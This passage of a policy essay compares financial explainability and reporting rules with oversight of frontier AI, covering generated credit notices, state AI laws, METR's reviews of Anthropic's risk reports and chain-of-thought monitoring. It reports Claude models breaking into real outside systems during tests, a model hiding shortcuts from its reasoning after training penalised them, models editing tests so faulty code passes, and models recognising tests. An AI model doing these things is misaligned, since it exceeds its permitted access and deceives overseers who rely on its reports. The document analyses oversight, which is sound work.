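If a bank allows only sentences that match its table, the narrative will contain little that a template couldn't produce. A template can produce "Your card balances, at 85% of your limit, counted against you" and will never get the direction wrong if the table is right. The bank would be paying for a language model, a checker and a set of records to get slightly more varied wording.

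The readability studies don't resolve this objection, because they compare prose with technical output. Mermigkis and colleagues found that readers needed about 13 years of schooling to understand the generated text, compared with 22 for the raw output, but 13 years is still demanding for a letter to the general public. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), readers rated stories higher than SHAP plots for narrative coherence, at 4.04 against 3.79 out of 5 in one test. No lender would send an applicant a SHAP plot, so the relevant comparison is with a well-written template, which none of these studies tested.

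A bank can use a language model to offer explanations in several languages without having it write each letter. Some participants in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) particularly valued explanations in their native language, and people without technical training benefited most from the added text. Covering both directions of every factor in a credit model with 24 inputs takes only 48 sentences, or 480 in ten languages. A language model could draft them all in an afternoon, and qualified people could check each one once. Reusing the checked sentences would give applicants clear prose in their own language without risking a new error in each letter. Writing each letter afresh is riskier in languages that the bank's reviewers can't read, and Van den Bulck and colleagues tested only English.

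For routine refusals, a bank should therefore use language models to improve its templates and leave the individual letters to ordinary software. Generating text for each case makes more sense when the facts vary too much for fixed sentences. This can happen when a loan officer gives an unusual reason, no template covers a combination of factors, an applicant asks a follow-up question, or a crime report has to describe a customer's transactions.

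### Results that would justify use

No regulator has set an acceptable error rate for generated narratives. The following thresholds are judgments about what a cautious bank should require.

*Model validation.* A language model could summarise test results for validators, who can look up the originals. The bank should first test it by having it summarise past validation reports, including some with serious failures. Every figure should match its source, and no summary should omit a failed test.

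*Customer notices.* The bank should first validate the method that computes the reasons. It should then run about 3,000 test letters through the whole process and find no wrong, invented or missing principal reason, which would make an error rate above one in 1,000 unlikely. People should check these letters by hand, because the automatic checker can't show which errors it misses. The label-swapping test should show no meaningful differences between groups, and any advice should come from a rerun of the credit model. The bank should choose the narrative over a good template only if a test shows that applicants understand the narrative better.

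For crime reports, a program should match every amount, date and direction of transfer to the ledger, and any statement not drawn from the ledger should cite a specific note. Investigators should catch at least 95% of the invented facts and omissions planted in test reports, including omissions of facts that favour the customer. The bank should also time investigators with and without the tool, including time spent on corrections. The case for generated text is strongest here, because each report needs its own account of the facts and an investigator already has to examine the evidence.

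## What financial rules suggest for explanation duties on frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also depend on systems that nobody can fully explain. They have to account for much larger harms than a wrongly refused loan, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules on what these developers should report.

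Each financial regime has a feature that could carry over to frontier AI. Model risk management requires people with independence and standing to challenge a developer's account of its own model. Notice rules require firms to give the person affected by a decision the actual reasons for it. Crime reporting gets the facts of an event to an authority quickly, even if nobody yet knows why it happened.

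### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and committed Anthropic to providing such access unilaterally.

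Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example of such an evaluator, has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

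As the objection says, embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of supervisors, so calling them supervisors is misleading. They more closely resemble a bank's model validators, the layer of scrutiny below supervisors. Validators usually work for the bank and can't fine it, but their criticism can still get a model changed.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. These conditions match two of the three parts of effective challenge, and the third is the standing to get a model changed. METR will publish its risk assessments, which puts pressure on Anthropic but doesn't give METR the power to stop a release.

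### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

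New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she announced that its oversight office would be part of the Department of Financial Services, which issued the Part 504 rules on monitoring for money laundering. The office's staff therefore have colleagues who already check whether banks document and test their detection systems.

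Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own framework or also test its judgments about risk.

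The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for the most evidence. Signing it is voluntary, but the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties on models with systemic risk. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify the decision to accept the remaining risk and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also contain test results, with random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the tests themselves.

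| Law or code | What developers disclose | Evidence behind it | Explanation of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risk assessments | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework, incidents within 72 hours | No independent audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
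| EU code of practice | Reports to the AI Office, mostly unpublished | Test results, samples, reasons for accepting the risk, outside evaluation | Only after a serious incident |

The last entry comes closest to requiring an explanation of what a model did. After a serious incident, a signatory must give the AI Office a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The wording allows a behavioural account ("the model did this when given these files and this instruction") and doesn't require a description of the computation inside the model.

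None of the four gives an affected person a right to the reasons for a decision. Someone refused a loan by a lender that uses a frontier model still has rights against the lender under credit and privacy law.

Another weakness of the state laws is that the developer writes the framework it then has to follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If a developer can be fined for breaking the legally binding document but gains nothing by exceeding it, it has good reason to keep that document modest. Regulation B avoids this problem by setting the standard itself, requiring lenders to give specific and accurate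 reasons whatever their own policies promise.

### Reporting what a model did

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found a fourth incident.

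Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained an incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

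The July disclosure would have been incomplete even if every sentence in it were true. A suspicious activity report can fail through omission in the same way. Anthropic found the omission because it was preparing raw records for an outsider, which is a good argument for requiring developers to keep such records and let someone else see them.

The wider search is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a small test. If a search catches a share *c* of incidents, the probability that it finds all four is c⁴, and

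0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

so on that result alone the true catch rate could be as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, which makes them easier to find together than four unrelated incidents would be. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting several dozen varied incidents in the transcripts, as a bank can do with false reasons in letters.

Anthropic also had trouble explaining why the incidents happened. According to Calvin's list, it told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Claude could not have reached those systems without the configuration error, but it also would not have broken in if it had recognised that they were real and stopped. The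 two causes had this effect only in combination, like the short credit history and heavy use of credit in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. A rule modelled on Regulation B would require a developer to name both.

Crime reporting suggests a more practical order, in which developers report what happened first and explain the cause later. A bank reports what a customer did while the motive is still uncertain, and it can file again if the activity continues. A report under SB 53 similarly gives the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. A language model could help draft that statement from the logs, and a program could check the times, systems and commands against them. A later report can give the cause, once someone has investigated. METR's July 2026 proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment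 incidents*, sets out the questions such investigations should answer, the access researchers might need and how to share the findings.

The financial rule also covers more events. A bank must file a report when it has reason to suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The four break-ins might not have met that definition. A lower threshold would produce more inconsequential reports, which banks also complain about. But only a few frontier developers would be filing them, and an authority that receives reports only of disasters can't look for the patterns that precede them.

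Short deadlines help less than they seem to because they generally run from when a company learns of an incident. A developer that discovers a January break-in in August can still report it on time.

### METR's review of a risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how outside challenge works in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended, into eight claims. In outline, they are:

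1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without getting caught.
2. Known forms of misalignment should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should also cause little harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did lead towards a catastrophe, safeguards would probably limit the harm.
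6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit it even if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that this was up from "very low" in Anthropic's previous report.

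*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They hadn't yet received the employee-like access announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

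Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

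Both documents give a rating of "low", but their reasons differ, and that difference matters more than the shared rating. An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, while one based on good safeguards might hold for longer. A reader who saw only the ratings would miss this. METR also needed the internal version to reach its finding about monitoring, so a reviewer who saw only what the law makes public would probably have been too favourable.

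The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review might catch mistakes, but a bank couldn't count it as effective challenge, because Claude is one of the company's own models and has no authority to delay a release.

METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about the use of AI to speed up research and development, including work on AI itself. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from this use was very low. Anthropic had judged the models' capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, whose answers were opinions rather than measurements, like the investigators' ratings of Co-Investigator AI.

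By November METR had much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

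*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement with its private report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, unlike the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet claimed in the Austrian credit case, but it presented an uncertain estimate close to two as if it were clearly below two.

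European credit law handles secrets better, because an authority or a court decides what a company may withhold, whereas Anthropic decides its own redactions. METR has the right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which at least warns the reader. A state that requires audits could let an official settle disputes over what the auditor may publish.

### Whether written reasoning can serve as an explanation

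At first sight, financial rules don't require the kind of explanation that a frontier model's written reasoning provides, and keeping that reasoning costs the developer almost nothing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It calls this method promising but imperfect, because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. It also warns that the method may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

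Monitoring requires less of a model's written reasoning than explanation does. If a model writes that it will edit a test so that its faulty program passes, a monitor can stop it even if the reasoning is incomplete. An explanation has to be accurate for each decision, including those where it mentions nothing unusual. The experiments with hidden hints and minority neighbourhoods showed that a model can leave out the factor that changed its answer. An admission in written reasoning is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no problem exists.

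Training can make a model's failure to mention a shortcut even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have made the model's behaviour seem to have improved far more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

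If a statute made written reasoning the official explanation of a model's conduct, and regulators punished developers for what it revealed, developers would have a motive to train the model to write reasoning that looks better. The reasoning would then no longer be worth reading. It would be safer for lawmakers to require developers to keep the reasoning unedited, as a bank keeps its attribution tables, and to disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalised its content. Auditors could check that disclosure against training records without judging whether any particular passage is faithful.

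Even without such mistakes, the evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are declining, some faster than expected.

One alternative is to look inside the model. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was shifting away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult. He reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

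These translations could reveal something the model leaves out of its written reasoning. But they are still post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's objection applies. If a language model does the translating, it may also write what would usually make sense instead of what the model actually did, as the credit narrators did when a factor had a surprising effect. Researchers can test a translation by altering the internal activity it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the text implies. A regulator should want results from such tests before accepting translated text as evidence.

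In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They wrote after a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. Their position conflicts with the explainability waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed for banks. Such a waiver would be especially hard to justify for an agent whose worst mistake might be irreversible. In banking, the supervisor would decide whether better performance justified the loss of explainability, but no official in the United States has that role for frontier models, so the developer decides.

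### Where the comparison with finance is weakest

*Frontier models have no short list of inputs.* The invented credit model has four, and an exact Shapley calculation with 20 inputs needs 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If every word of a 1,000-word prompt counts as an input, the number of combinations is

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

which no computer could run. The prompt is also only part of the story, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and respond to what it finds at each one.

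Someone investigating an incident can reduce the number of combinations to test by grouping the inputs. Five groups, such as the instructions, the user's request, a retrieved document, the list of tools and the earlier conversation, have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Running each 30 times to average out randomness takes 960 runs. The result might show that the retrieved document led the model to break a rule, but not which sentence did so or why. That is about as specific as a principal reason in a refusal notice, and a developer could reasonably provide it after a serious incident. Providing it for every answer a chatbot gives would be neither feasible nor necessary.

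*Catastrophes leave no record to test against.* A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm from weapons-related misuse are highly uncertain because historical data are lacking. A clean record is little help. If developers had released 30 similar models without a catastrophe, the highest risk per model still reasonably consistent with that record would be

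1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

which nobody would accept. The next model also won't be similar, because it will be more capable.

Banks face a similar problem. International capital rules rely on models to estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only about once in a thousand years, and no bank has data covering that long a period. Supervisors respond with stress tests and with minimum capital requirements that don't depend on the bank's model. Stress tests carry over well to frontier AI, since developers can put an AI model in simulated situations where misbehaviour would be advantageous. Capital requirements don't carry over well, because capital can cover loan losses but can't undo mass deaths.

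Developers can also do outcomes analysis on smaller failures. A developer could predict before release how often a model will take forbidden shortcuts or evade a monitor, and later publish the prediction beside the result. Accurate predictions about minor misconduct would make the developer's judgments about serious misconduct more credible, though extrapolating from one to the other would remain a matter of opinion. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that dangerous capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

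Another item on the same list is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a problem that credit validators never face. A logistic regression gives the same output for the same input in testing and in use, but a frontier model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for a frontier model than for a credit model, and records from actual use, such as Anthropic's transcripts, deserve more weight than they get in banking.

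US bank supervisors excluded generative AI, including language models, from their model risk guidance, SR 26-2. But they did not find that independent challenge fails for such models, and the OCC has since accepted that principles from model risk management may be instructive for them. The exclusion is therefore a weaker objection to recommending bank model rules for frontier developers than it seems.

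The exclusion means that advocates can't point to years of US experience applying these principles to language models. They also can't rely much on SR 26-2, which isn't enforceable even for credit models. For now, METR's reviews are among the most detailed published attempts to challenge a developer's account of a large language model. Bank supervisors writing their own rules for generative AI could learn from these reviews, including from their redactions.
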